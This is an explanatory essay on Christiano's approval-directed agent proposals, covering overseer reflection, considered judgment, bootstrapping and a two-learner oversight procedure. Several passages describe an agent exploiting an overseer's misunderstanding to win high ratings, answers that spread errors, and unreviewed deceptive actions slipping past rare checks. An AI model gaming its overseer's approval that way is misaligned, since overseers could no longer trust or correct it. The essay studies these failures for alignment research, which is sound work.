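# Whose approval counts in the original approval-directed agent proposals

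## The 2014 proposal: choosing the action an overseer would rate highest

An approval-directed agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that chooses actions by predicting how highly a particular person, the overseer, would rate them. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), proposed the design in an essay of 1 December 2014. He was then a doctoral student in learning theory and later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI (Filan 2021). The design was an alternative to the goal-directed agent, which chooses actions to bring about some outcome. Most writers on AI safety at the time assumed that powerful machines would pursue goals, and asked how to make those goals agreeable. Christiano asked whether a useful machine needed such a goal at all.

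The proposal depends on the meaning of "would rate", which Christiano specified differently in different places. Sometimes the overseer is a person who has thought for a very long time, sometimes a person with AI assistants, and sometimes a person weighing an action's probable consequences. These overseers might rate the same action differently, and much of the later argument about approval depends on which one a writer has in mind.

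### Hugh and Arthur

The essay, which the wiki Arbital reproduces as *Approval directed agents*, describes a human named Hugh and a machine named Arthur. Arthur estimates "the expected rating Hugh would give each action if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest estimate. In symbols, if R(a) is the rating Hugh would give action a, Arthur picks the a with the largest expected value of R(a). A goal-directed agent instead picks the a with the largest expected value of U, where U scores the resulting state of the world.

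Suppose an agent has to book Hugh a dental appointment. A goal-directed agent that wants the earliest possible appointment may well lie to the receptionist that Hugh is in agony, because the lie doesn't count against that option unless someone included honesty in the goal. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, considers the same options (taking Thursday at three, joining the cancellation list, or lying about the pain) and predicts how highly Hugh would rate each one. The lie gets a low rating because Hugh would disapprove of it, even if no programmer foresaw it.

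Hugh cares about consequences too. He likes the cancellation list because it may get him seen sooner. Christiano accepts that the two designs will often use the same rules of thumb, perhaps in most cases. They differ in that consequences affect Arthur's decision only through Hugh's opinion of the act, so Arthur gives no weight to a benefit that Hugh would never notice.

In the rule as Christiano states it, Hugh never rates anything, so there is no actual rating for Arthur to bring about. Approval therefore differs from an ordinary goal, even though both rules maximize something. Everitt (2018) classes the proposal as a counterfactual design because the agent optimizes the approval someone would give after thinking about the action for a long time, when most likely no one will think about it at all.

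Arthur also does not have to contain a copy of Hugh. A commenter on Christiano's post *Recent AI safety work* asked how Arthur would differ from an upload of Hugh's mind. Christiano replied that the agent no more simulates a person than a goal-directed agent simulates the universe. Both make predictions, which can be good or bad. As a small example of a crude version, he described a function he had recently written that used a mediocre heuristic to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimization. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B", trained a model to predict his labels, and let the model decide when to use A, when to use B and when to ask him.

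### The weaker of the two

The rule limits Arthur's decisions to the level of whichever of the two is less able, Arthur or Hugh. In chess, if Hugh would mistake a sound sacrifice for a blunder, he would give it a low rating, and Arthur would not play it. A weak Arthur would also miss moves that Hugh would have liked. This limit matters most for the tasks where machines would be most useful. *Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026), a post that defends the basic idea but rejects Christiano's later methods for building it, gives the example of an AI inventing futuristic nanotechnology. The AI considers a plan in terms that its supervisor has never encountered, so an imitation of that supervisor has no basis for scoring it.

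Christiano explains the limit by saying that Arthur acts only when a decision looks good to both of them. This somewhat overstates the rule, which uses Hugh's predicted rating and no separate verdict from Arthur. If Arthur can tell that Hugh would overrate an action because he misunderstands it, the rule still selects that action. Christiano acknowledges this later in the essay, warning that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might find and take such actions. The "minimum" therefore caps how much good Arthur can do, but it doesn't guarantee that both of them have judged every action to be good.

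With a ceiling like that, why would Hugh not do the work himself? Christiano answers with a list.

- Hugh only takes part in a hypothetical rating process, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs and spend his real time on the beach.
- He can, hypothetically, think about each decision for longer than would ever pay if he had to make it himself.
- He can judge at a finer grain. He might rate a chess program's choices about which lines to explore, and leave its final move alone. If Arthur makes billions of small choices a second and Hugh thinks hard about each, the resulting system can be much smarter than Hugh.
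- He can draw on extra resources, among them powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight.
- His side can grow by stages. Arthur might advise on how to define a better overseer, help the present one in real time, or serve as overseer to a more powerful successor. Christiano calls this bootstrapping.

The first item saves labour but doesn't improve the judgment. Of the others, only the finer grain leaves Hugh as he is. The rest replace him with someone who has more time, better tools, others to work with, or knowledge of how things turned out. Even the finer grain has an odd result, which Christiano points out and welcomes. A machine whose every part does what Hugh approves of may, as a whole, make decisions too subtle for him to follow, so he may approve of each step without being able to judge their combined result.

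### Judging an action and judging a future

Christiano considers his rule similar to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means describing what is good indirectly, by describing how to tell what is good. A programmer who cannot write down human values correctly might instead give the machine a procedure for finding them, such as working out what certain people would conclude after ideal deliberation. Christiano thought that the most credible proposals for giving a powerful agent its goals all took this form. But a procedure that has to judge outcomes needs a judge who could in principle evaluate the entire future of the universe, and he considered this overkill for the machines people would build in the near future. Approval-direction lets a modest overseer start with a modest agent and both improve together. He expected this process to turn out well as long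 as the early overseers approve of handing over to more powerful ones and can recognize which changes are improvements, though the second condition is demanding for an early overseer.

A year later, Christiano argued more fully that judging an action takes less capability than judging a future. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent maximizes V(a), the extent to which its human operator would consider a to be a good action "upon reflection". Christiano compares this with maximizing a utility function U over whole futures. A future could span billions of years and be full of worlds as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. He argues that a person would have to learn more than humanity knows, and become radically different and wiser, before they could say how much they would like such a future. But an overseer needs to know only everything the AI system knows to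 judge its action well enough to guide it.

In his illustration, one of two boxes, A and B, holds a diamond. Suppose the AI's evidence makes box A 70 per cent likely, but the diamond is in B. Unlimited reflection would reveal this, but the AI cannot foresee that result, so its best guess at the final verdict is still A. A person who studies the same evidence for at least as long as the AI will also favour A. The AI therefore opens the same box whether it predicts the person's opinion or the diamond's location, and the unlimited reflection does not improve its choice.

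The argument holds only while the overseer understands as much as the AI does. If the AI glimpsed the diamond in B but the overseer's evidence stayed the same, the overseer would still rate A higher. The AI would predict this correctly and open A, although it knows the box is empty. This condition is easy enough to meet with a weak system, but it gets much harder as systems become stronger. Christiano called it a key question whether people can use AI assistants to understand everything their AI systems understand, and he later named the difficulty the informed oversight problem.

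### Act-based agents

In *Act-based agents*, an essay also on Arbital, Christiano groups approval with two other ways to steer a machine by judgments about its next step. An approval-directed agent takes the action its user would most approve of. An imitation learner takes the action its user would tell it to take. A narrow value learner takes the action its user would prefer, based on what it has learned about the user's immediate aims.

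In the dental case, the three approaches could lead to different actions. If asked for instructions, Hugh might say "ring the surgery". If shown the option of the cancellation list, which had not occurred to him, he might rate it higher, so approval allows something here that imitation does not. A narrow value learner would work from Hugh's evident wish for an appointment that does not clash with his job, and would need neither an instruction nor a rating. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* contrasts this with an ambitious extreme, where an AI learns its user's preferences over very long-term outcomes so well that it could go on pursuing them after the user had died. At the narrow extreme, the AI learns that the user is trying to schedule an appointment.

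All three kinds share the drawback of having only as much foresight as the user, which is a more general form of the ceiling. Christiano thought users could manage this demand because they can use any technology they have, including other act-based agents, and delegate to people they trust. They also need only come close to matching the machine, so it seemed fine to him if a human took days to evaluate a decision that an AI made in seconds.

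Christiano was less sure what the class should include. A chess player has preferences about the move (castling looks best), its consequences (keeping the bishop), the result (winning), what the result brings (respect for a research team) and what that brings in turn (a fulfilling life). The player can also have preferences about single steps in the thinking that produces the move. Christiano said he did not know which differences between these levels matter, or at what point the robustness he hoped for fails.

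### The texts, and training on ratings since

He developed the idea over about sixteen months. The essays that matter here, with their original dates, are these:

- *Approval-directed agents*, 1 December 2014
- *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, 21 December 2014
- *Mimicry and Meeting Halfway*, 19 September 2015
- *Abstract approval-direction*, 28 November 2015
- *Scalable AI control*, 5 December 2015
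- *Humans Consulting HCH*, 29 January 2016
- *Approval-directed algorithm learning*, 21 February 2016
- *The Informed Oversight Problem*, 1 April 2016

The first two dates and the date of *Humans Consulting HCH* come from notes on the versions republished in 2018. The other dates come from the bibliography of Taylor (2016), a survey of open alignment problems that credits Christiano as the initial source of many of its ideas. *Act-based agents* and *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* have no date, though *Act-based agents* describes the approval proposal as recent work.

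In the 2014 version of the first essay, Christiano doubted that a black-box search, in which developers select systems by their outward behaviour with little insight into how those systems work, could produce an approval-directed agent. The republished version includes a note, evidently from 2016 or earlier, in which he retracts this, saying that such a search, or gradient descent (the standard method for training neural networks), probably could produce one.

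The change of mind matters because developers now build AI assistants with gradient descent. They ask people to score or compare a model's answers, then train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant until its answers score well with the reward model. People rate the answers with whatever time and knowledge they have, so the assistant learns from elicited approval, the rating a person actually gives, and not the rating Hugh would give after considering the answer at length.

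Some recent work is closer to the original. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the 2014 essay as a source for "approval feedback", in which a trusted overseer rewards good reasoning and planning. The method in *MONA* (2025) trains an agent on the immediate reward for a step plus an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. Later results never affect the reward for that step, so the agent gains nothing from a strategy whose purpose the overseer cannot see. DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that a highly powerful agent could still exploit approval feedback. In this work an actual overseer gives the ratings, rather than the hypothetical Hugh of the 2014 proposal.

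### What the rule does not settle

Christiano's two-step rule leaves out details needed to build Arthur, including exactly how long Hugh thinks. Under the rule, Hugh thinks "at length", but Christiano gives him a few hours when discussing implementation and "very long time periods" when listing ways to strengthen him. More time could change Hugh's judgment. He may be happy with Thursday at three after thinking for a minute, but remember within an hour that he promised to collect his daughter then.

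The list also gives Hugh many assistants, whom the rule doesn't mention, and allows Arthur to be one of them. If Arthur tells Hugh what it knows about the dentist, Hugh's rating will be better informed, but it will also depend on what Arthur chose to tell him.

It is also unclear what Hugh is rating. It could be the whole plan for getting an appointment, the phone call, or one sentence in the call, and the finer-grain argument depends on which it is. He could also rate the action by its expected results or its actual ones. Christiano advises Hugh to give the higher rating to the action he expects to have better consequences, yet the list of resources includes hindsight. If Arthur takes the Thursday slot on good evidence and the dentist then falls ill, Hugh would approve of the booking based on expectations, but with hindsight he would prefer that Arthur had called someone else.

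## Approval after reflection: how long the overseer thinks

Christiano described the judgment an agent should follow using time scales as different as an hour and ten thousand years, and he seldom explained how the short ones relate to the long ones. With an hour to think, Hugh remembers that he has to collect his daughter on Thursday and gives the dentist appointment a lower rating. With a week, he might ask around about the dentist, but nobody knows what he would think of the appointment after ten thousand years.

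Most of the wordings come from two essays on Arbital, the 2014 proposal and the 2015 definition of V(a). Two other Arbital texts give reflection more attention. *Implementing our considered judgment* mathematically defines a person's settled answer to a question. In *Safe AI from question-answering*, an AI asks which decision its user would think best after considering the situation "at great length".

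| Christiano's wording | Time allowed | What the overseer can draw on | Who does the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "considered it at length" (the 2014 rule) | Unspecified | Unspecified | Nobody; Arthur predicts the rating |
| "a few hours" (2014, a question for a language system) | A few hours | An understanding of the situation, a desk, normal conditions | Nobody; the system predicts the rating |
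| "a very long time" (2014, ways to strengthen Hugh) | More than would ever be practical | Possibly computers, assistants, hindsight | Nobody |
| "upon reflection" (2015, V(a)) | Left to a formal definition | At least what the AI knows | Depends on the definition |
| "week-long" (2015, the version for supervised learning) | About a week | Existing AI systems | Real people, to produce training data |
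| "a few days" (considered judgment) | A few days per question | Friends, experiments, programs, and instant access to their own considered answers | A real person for about 1% of questions |
| "at great length" (question-answering) | No limit | New sciences, a smarter mind, a simulated civilization | Nobody, ever |

The version with a few hours is the most concrete. A system that can estimate the truth of any English sentence supposes that Hugh understood the current situation and had a few hours to rate an action between 0 and 1, then estimates his answer. The assumption that Hugh understood the situation matters more than the number of hours. If the action belongs to a plan for running a chemical plant, Hugh might need a year to understand it, but the system assumes he already does, so the few hours are only for using that understanding to rate the action.

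Christiano deliberately left the reflection time in V(a) unspecified because he thought "upon reflection" still needed a definition. He called it a tricky philosophical problem to get from a physical person, who makes errors, to what that person would do without them. He preferred to define an explicit process of reflection based on how the person actually behaves, rather than treating people as rational agents and inferring their aims.

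### Reflection that nobody carries out

In the 2014 proposal, Hugh never actually rates anything, so a long reflection is no less practical than a short one. The question-answering design on Arbital makes full use of this. It starts with a box that answers questions at least as well as some reference human. The AI makes one yes-or-no choice at a time, and for each choice it asks the box what the user would decide. This hardly restricts the AI, since a series of such choices can spell out any message.

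Christiano defines "the user" by giving examples of the user's behaviour and a method for learning a model from those examples. He defines "at great length" by describing an imaginary environment where the modelled user can work for as long as they like. They might make themselves smarter, develop new branches of science or simulate a civilization before they answer 0 or 1.

He then proves a result about this AI, assuming that the user gives each possible outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and answers 0 or 1 at random, with the gap between the two probabilities equal to the gap in utility between the outcomes. If answering 1 would lead to an outcome worth 0.7 and answering 0 to one worth 0.5, the user answers 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4.

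Suppose this AI, A, has a rival, B, whose results the deliberating user would value more highly by 0.3. At each of B's decisions, A could take over either just before the decision or just after it. The difference in utility between these two cases equals the difference in how likely B and A are to match the user's answer. Over the whole sequence, these differences add up to 0.3 because the intermediate terms cancel. So B must match the user's answers more often than A does on the questions B faced. Anyone who can build a better agent than A can therefore also build a better question-answering box.

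The proof shows that A makes the best possible use of its box. It gives no reason to trust the deliberation, which Christiano saw as the major problem with the scheme. Nobody can ever run the deliberation, so nobody can test whether he defined it sensibly. The imagined user's experiences are also nothing like everyday life, so this user may diverge from the real one, perhaps by deciding that they live in a simulation and then behaving erratically. And the AI never gets training examples of the kind of question it has to answer. Christiano didn't think these problems were fatal, and he expected that if the system failed, it would probably just not work.

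Limiting reflection to a few hours avoids most of this. Someone can ask the real Hugh to reflect for an afternoon, compare his rating with Arthur's prediction, and correct Arthur if the prediction was wrong. Christiano moved in this direction in the 2015 essay on Arbital. He favoured supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers. People must actually reflect to produce those answers, and Christiano suggested they do so through relatively short exchanges with existing AI systems, lasting a week for instance. He called it "a big open question" whether such a short process could leave a person well enough informed.

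The 2014 essay already described a version that sets no length for Hugh's reflection. Hugh can rate any action at any time, and Arthur predicts the rating he would give. If Hugh thinks about an action for ten seconds, Arthur learns to predict the judgments he reaches in that time.

### Considered judgment

Considered judgment falls between unlimited reflection and an afternoon of thinking at a desk. The person thinks for only a few days, but in that time they can use the results of any amount of other thinking.

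The definition on Arbital represents questions and answers as computer files of at most one gigabyte. J is a function that takes a question and immediately returns an answer. A person works on a question Q for a few days and then writes down an answer. During that time they can write programs, run experiments, talk to friends and call J on any question as often as they like. R^J is the function that maps each question to the answer the person writes when they have access to J.

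R^J, the person's judgment with access to J, should be at least as good as J, because the person can always start from J's answer and improve it. If J = R^J, further work changes nothing, and Christiano says that J reflects the person's considered judgment. In the dental case, Hugh is asked whether Arthur should take the Thursday appointment. He asks J what he has promised to do that day and how much worse his tooth could get in a week. Each reply is what Hugh would have written after spending a few days on just that question, also with J's help.

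It isn't obvious that such a J exists. Suppose Hugh receives the question "Will J answer no to this question?", looks up J's answer, and truthfully reports whether it was no. Hugh then always writes the opposite of J's answer, so no fixed answer from J can match his. But J can answer at random. If J answers yes with probability p, Hugh writes yes with probability 1 − p, and these probabilities are equal when p is one half.

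Christiano relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem for the general case. There are finitely many possible files, so a finite list of probabilities, one for each question-answer pair, describes any randomized J. These lists form a closed, bounded region without holes or dents. Turning J into R^J maps each point of this region to a point in the same region. The map is continuous because the person can call J only finitely many times in a few days, so a slight change in J's probabilities only slightly changes the probabilities of what they write. Brouwer proved that every continuous map of such a region into itself leaves at least one point unchanged, and here that point is a J with J = R^J.

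Chess shows what the definition can achieve. In one position, White has two moves, a and b. After a, Black can reply with a1, which loses, or a2, which wins. After b, Black can reply with b1 or b2, and both lose. Someone asks whether White can force a win.

- At the four final positions, the person sees the result on the board and writes it down without help. Any J that equals R^J must therefore be right about all four.
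- After move a, the choice is Black's, so White wins only if every reply loses for Black. The person asks J about a1 and a2, finds that a2 saves Black, and writes "no". After move b they find no such reply and write "yes".
- In the starting position the choice is White's, so one good move is enough. The person asks J about a and b and writes "yes".

Real chess has a much larger game tree, but the person still has just as little to do at each position. Christiano reasons backward from the checkmates to conclude that considered judgment can determine perfectly whether White has a winning strategy, even though nobody could search the whole game in a few days.

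The argument works only if every line of play ends. If two positions can repeat forever, the answer for each may depend on the answer for the other. "White wins" is then consistent for both, and so is "White loses", although the game is really a draw. Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one solution, and here there are several.

### Doubts about considered judgment

Christiano's first doubt is that reflection may not improve a person's judgment. A four-year-old given a few days and access to their own considered answers would probably have no better opinion on political economy than their first reaction, and a wiser version of ourselves might see us the same way. Christiano replies that adults know to ask questions such as "How should I approach this question?" and have enough time to use the answers. With this help, a child would still play terrible chess, while an adult would probably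 play perfectly.

I would not extend the chess comparison very far.

In chess, the adult can build on answers that are certainly right because the rules settle every final position, but political economy has no such positions, so the adult has only other opinions to build on. Christiano also gave the more modest reply that even if adults fail in the same way as the child, their considered judgment would probably still be much wiser than their current judgment.

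His other main doubt concerns answers that spread errors. He describes a "virus", V, an answer that makes anyone who reads it give that same answer to whatever question they are working on. If J returned V for every question, R^J would too, and V would count as the person's considered judgment. He thought such an extreme case unlikely, partly because people can answer some questions directly and would hardly respond to them with a complicated virus.

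Milder versions are more plausible. A person can look for the best way to get to the moon by dividing all possible plans into two groups, asking J for the best plan in each, and comparing the two. This search selects whichever plan wins comparisons, so it may turn up one that is persuasive but unsound.

Christiano proposed that the person guard against errors by asking whether reading an answer would lead them into a mistake, checking results in several ways, and splitting work into smaller pieces. He compared this to computing with unreliable parts, which works only if the correction step removes more errors than it adds. Small errors add up quickly when an answer depends on many others. If it depends on forty, each independently 99 per cent reliable, all forty are right only about two-thirds of the time. Christiano's intuition was that careful people would remove errors faster than they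 introduced them, but he did not prove it.

Christiano runs into a different difficulty when he tries to build J from a machine that predicts the next entry in a log. Ninety-nine times in a hundred, the machine only predicts what the person would answer. In the remaining case, the person also does the few days of work on a training question, and the result goes into the log. Christiano at first drew the training questions at random from all possible files, nearly all of which are gibberish, so a machine could be right about 99.999 per cent of them and wrong about every meaningful question.

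Random questions could also mislead the person. Someone who flips 100,000 coins and sees them spell out a sensible question about scientific method will suspect something odd is going on, and may respond to that instead of the question. Christiano linked this closely to problems that Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev, two participants in online discussions of decision theory and AI, had raised with an earlier definition of enlightened judgment, though he didn't restate their objections. He proposed having the machine generate training questions that resemble the ones J really receives, so that a sensible question would not be a freak event for either the machine or the person.

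Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, raised the problem of multiple solutions in 2018 in response to *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). In that post, Christiano described a close relative of considered judgment as the best way he then knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment". Hugh consults a machine that imitates Hugh consulting the machine, and so on without end. Slepnev asked what would exclude a universal answer that brainwashes each reader into repeating it. Christiano agreed that the definition can have a whole class of solutions when the chain of questions never ends, and said that if one of them is bad, somebody has to rule it out. Another commenter, Vaniver, suggested passing along a count of how often Hugh has already divided the question. If the count has a limit, whoever reaches it answers without help, and only one solution remains.

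The length of such a reflection is hard to state, as the same exchange shows. Slepnev proposed a limited version with ten levels, where each person thinks for one day and can put ten questions to the level below. That makes about 1.1 billion working days, or three million years of thought, although nobody thinks for longer than a day. He and Christiano disagreed, in effect, about whether many short reflections can achieve what one long one can. Christiano guessed that this version could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. Slepnev pointed out that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

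### Enough reflection to match the AI

Christiano's 2015 argument about the diamond and the two boxes, under "Accessibility" in the Arbital essay, also offers a way to decide how much reflection is enough. Hugh needs enough to know what the AI knows, "and nothing more".

If Hugh rates opening the box with the diamond at 1 and opening the other at 0, then Arthur, who is 70 per cent confident that the diamond is in box A, expects ratings of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Arthur expects the same ratings whether it predicts a Hugh who has reflected without limit or one who has only Arthur's evidence, so the extra reflection doesn't change what Arthur does.

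Too little reflection does make a difference. Suppose the 70 per cent figure comes from a long calculation, and Hugh would stop after an hour, when box A looked only 40 per cent likely to hold the diamond. Arthur correctly predicts ratings of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and opens B. By Arthur's own estimate, this cuts the chance of finding the diamond from 70 per cent to 30.

Hugh therefore has to think for at least as long as Arthur, with at least as much evidence. A few hours may be plenty for supervising an appointment-booking program but far too short for supervising a machine that does the equivalent of a year's research before it acts. A fixed time limit, like the one in the 2014 question, becomes less adequate as the machine improves.

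Christiano concluded that if the overseer only has to keep up with the AI, real people might be able to do the necessary reflection with help from AI systems. Their answers could then serve as training data, which he thought turned the proposal from something very speculative into "something we could literally build today".

### When thinking changes the thinker

The diamond example assumes that Hugh wants the diamond, but this assumption becomes less safe the longer he thinks. In the 2014 essay on Arbital, Christiano warned that the question of what Hugh would say after thinking for a very long time "might have a surprising answer". Thinking harder, or finding himself inside a thought experiment, might change Hugh's priorities. He might care less about the real world or become convinced that he was living in a simulation.

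Short and long reflection are no longer equivalent if reflection can change what Hugh wants. Suppose Arthur can also leave both boxes shut, and thinks there is an even chance that unlimited reflection would make Hugh renounce possessions. Hugh would then rate leaving the boxes shut at 1 and opening either at 0. If he doesn't renounce possessions, he rates leaving the boxes shut at 0. Arthur's expected ratings are now 0.35 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.5 for doing nothing, so it does nothing, although Hugh as he is now would consider this the worst choice. With the same evidence as Arthur and a few hours to think, Hugh would still send it to box A. Stopping once Hugh has caught up with Arthur is therefore safe when reflection only adds facts, but not when it changes what he wants, because the decision could then change at any point.

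Christiano thought the danger of long reflection was particularly severe for one of his earlier ideas. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) precisely specified a goal for an AI. The AI would adopt the values that a simulated person eventually reached, given enormous resources to think with. He didn't think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but he believed it was the first precise specification that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. By 2014 he was calling this kind of reflection "truly outlandish", and thought that approval didn't require anything like it. A few hours of reflection is close enough to ordinary life that he wouldn't expect his values or beliefs to change much, and it leaves little time for lines of thought that nobody anticipated.

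For stronger machines, Christiano relied on bootstrapping, partly because small changes to the overseer are easier to predict than large ones. But Hugh may approve of a slightly wiser Hugh, who approves of a slightly wiser one again, and so on until the overseer is someone the original Hugh would have refused to put in charge. Christiano answered that the overseer's values stay the same as the overseer changes, but his warning about long reflection gives reason to doubt this.

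Perhaps the Hugh who renounces possessions has seen something true. We need a standard for good reflection to judge whether his change of heart is an insight or a mistake, and philosophers have struggled to supply one. According to idealizing subjectivism, a popular view, what is valuable for a person is whatever they would value after some ideal process, such as learning all the relevant facts and thinking them over calmly. But there are many such processes, and they may give different results.

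Hugh has a mix of habits, desires and intuitions, some of which conflict. An ideal process of reflection is supposed to turn them into something coherent, so it has to change his values as well as add to his knowledge. Two copies of Hugh might read every book ever written, but in a different order. Because early books affect how a reader takes the later ones, one copy could end up an ascetic and the other a devoted collector, even with the same information. More facts won't decide between them, because they disagree about what matters.

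Asking Hugh how he should reflect does not help much either. His present opinions about how to reflect may conflict, like his other opinions, and if he relies on them alone, he can never discover that he chose a bad method. Leaving the choice to an idealized Hugh is circular, because a process that turned him into a fanatic would produce a Hugh who thoroughly approved of that process. On this argument, there may be no further fact that determines which possible Hugh's verdict is the real result of his reflection.

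A defender can hope that most reasonable processes of reflection reach similar conclusions, or can accept some vagueness, as we do with the word "bald", which has no sharp boundary but clearly applies to some people. Every plausible version of Hugh after reflection will presumably disapprove of telling the receptionist that he is in agony when he isn't. Approval-direction has an advantage here because it mostly needs verdicts on next steps, and these versions of Hugh are more likely to agree about those than about the whole future. Christiano made a related suggestion in 2015, that preferences about an AI's behaviour might be good enough to guide it even after a fairly limited idealization.

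The advantage is smaller when the next step has major consequences. If Arthur has to decide whether to hand its supervision to a new overseer, the ascetic and the collector may recommend different successors, and the choice could affect everything Arthur does afterwards. Considered judgment has the same problem. Christiano's definition holds the person and their surroundings fixed, which removes one source of disagreement. But if several versions of J equal R^J, reconsidering any of them leaves it unchanged, and the equation provides no basis for choosing between them.

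### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how far a person's judgment moves when they get more time, and whether a machine can predict where it will end up. They worked at Oxford University and the research organization Ought, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published the report. They cited Christiano's act-based agents as one motivation, and argued that imitating human decisions is promising only if the machine imitates deliberate ones.

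Collecting millions of slow judgments is impractical. Finding the errors in a video lecture might take five hours of checking, but a viewer can form an impression in 30 seconds, and that impression is often roughly right. The researchers wanted to know whether a machine could learn to predict slow judgments from many fast ones and a few slow ones.

They gave volunteers two kinds of question. In the Fermi task, volunteers compared quantities by rough estimation, without looking anything up, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and could search the web. For each question, the volunteers gave a probability and could then revise it twice. In the Fermi task, they had 15 seconds for the fast judgment, another 60 for the medium one and another 180 for the slow one.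 The Politifact periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The Fermi data contain 18,577 judgments from 619 people, and the Politifact data contain 7,974 from 594.

People often started near 50 per cent and grew more confident in one direction or the other with more time. Their slow answers were more accurate on average, but the improvement was smaller than the researchers had hoped. Confident first answers rarely changed much.

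Evans and colleagues then tested several algorithms on slow judgments they had kept out of the training data. The error below is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the one the person gave, so lower is better.

| Method of prediction | Fermi | Politifact |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50 per cent | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Regression trained with all the available slow judgments | 0.098 | 0.123 |
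| The same regression with most slow judgments removed | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| Predict that the person gives the true answer with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| Predict the average response to true or to false statements | 0.111 | 0.112 |

The regression reduced the error by 29 per cent on the Fermi task and by 10 per cent on Politifact, compared with always predicting 50 per cent. In the third row, the researchers removed the slow judgments for 97 per cent of person-question pairs. The regression kept 60 per cent of its improvement on Fermi questions and about 70 per cent on Politifact. Fast judgments can evidently replace many slow ones, at least when the two are as similar as they were here.

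In the fourth row, a predictor that had the correct answers and predicted that people would reach them did far worse than one that always predicted 50 per cent. This bears on the diamond argument because predicting the facts is the same as predicting a person's opinion only when the person also knows the facts, and after a few minutes these volunteers clearly didn't.

The regression pooled everyone's judgments on a question and predicted the same slow answer for each person. The researchers had expected to use differences between individuals, but most people had answered only a few questions, and real differences in skill were hard to tell from noise. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well an agent like Arthur could predict one particular overseer's judgments.

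The researchers concluded that their data had serious limitations and was unlikely to make a good test. They recommended tasks that need more thought, where each bit of extra work improves the answer a little. Volunteers had at most eight minutes in total for each Politifact judgment and could stop sooner, so the study compares quick judgments with a few minutes of thought, well short of the few hours that Christiano gave Hugh. Both tasks also have correct answers, whereas approval depends partly on what a person wants. The team tried a third task closer to approval, which asked researchers how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers contributed for them to use the results.

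## Approval by an overseer with AI assistants

Hugh has limited time to rate Arthur's actions. Three weeks after the original proposal, Christiano posted the idea of letting Hugh consult AI systems while he rates, including copies of the system he is rating. The overseer is then Hugh together with whatever assistants he has at the time, and those assistants improve as training goes on.

### Hugh consults Arthur

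In *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, Christiano starts with an overseer who is weak but has plenty of time. A weak agent that thinks for long enough can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can oversee one slightly smarter still, and so on up to the limit of the available technology. Developers define the rating of an action as what the overseer, Hugh, would say if they asked him about it instead of letting the agent, Arthur, take it. Hugh may ask Arthur questions while deciding on a rating. Arthur's answers are also actions, so Hugh rates them by the same rule, again with Arthur's help. The definition covers this whole endless series of ratings before Arthur has done anything.

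Nobody has to write out the series. Each time Arthur proposes an action, there is some chance that the developers actually ask Hugh to rate it, and they train a model on the ratings they collect.

Suppose Arthur proposes to put Hugh on the dentist's cancellation list. Hugh asks a second copy of Arthur whether anything is wrong with this. The copy, which has had almost no training, replies that all is well. Hugh doesn't trust it, so he spends half an hour reading the dentist's terms and finds that patients on the list pay a deposit, which they lose if they turn down a slot. He rates the proposal 0.3 out of 1 and gives the copy's reply a low rating because it missed the deposit. Both ratings become training data, so Arthur learns something about which bookings Hugh likes and what a useful answer to his question contains.

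Some months later, Arthur proposes a dental insurance policy with forty pages of conditions, more than Hugh would ever read. Hugh asks a copy of Arthur, which has now had some training, to find the worst one. The copy points him to page 31, which excludes crowns for the first year. Hugh needs a crown. He checks the page in two minutes and rates the policy 0.2. On his own, he would have skimmed the summary and rated it 0.7. Arthur can now learn from a rating that Hugh could not have produced in the first round.

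The gain depends on how well Hugh can check what the copy tells him. He could confirm the exclusion on page 31 by reading it, but if the copy had passed over a worse one on page 12, he would have found out only if he or another copy had checked for others. And the copy had learned what to look for from ratings that Hugh gave when he had less help.

It is also unclear whether Arthur should now follow Hugh's earlier ratings or his later ones, because the training data contain both. If Hugh had given a similar policy 0.7 before he had a useful assistant, a model that fits both ratings equally well would predict their average, 0.45, which matches neither. Christiano writes that Arthur adjusts to increasingly powerful overseers as the data accumulate. This suggests that later ratings should replace earlier ones, but he gives no rule for doing so.

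### Learner A and learner B

*Concrete approval-directed agents*, another of Christiano's essays on Arbital, turns the idea into a procedure that a programmer could have written at the time. It uses two learning algorithms. A proposes actions, and B can object to them. Each time the system has to act, it goes through these steps:

1. A proposes an action. With a probability of 99 per cent, the system carries it out and moves on.
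2. Otherwise, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B lets it pass, the system carries it out and B scores 0.
3. If B challenges, the system holds the action back and calls a human operator.
4. The operator examines the proposal with as many further agents as she likes. They follow the same steps, except that B gets a chance to challenge every one of their actions.
5. The operator gives A a score of +1 or −1 for the proposal, and B a score of +1 or −1 for the challenge.
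6. The system takes no action and asks A for a new proposal.

If B assigns probability p to the operator upholding a challenge, its expected score for challenging is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Staying silent scores 0, so B scores best by challenging whenever p is above one half. B therefore gains nothing by raising a fault that the operator would never understand.

A gets a score only when the operator reviews its proposal, so it learns to act as if a review were coming. Most of its actions go ahead without one. If A proposes telling the receptionist that Hugh is in agony, it tells the lie at least 99 times in 100. The procedure protects Hugh mainly by training A to stop proposing such actions, and only rarely by blocking one.

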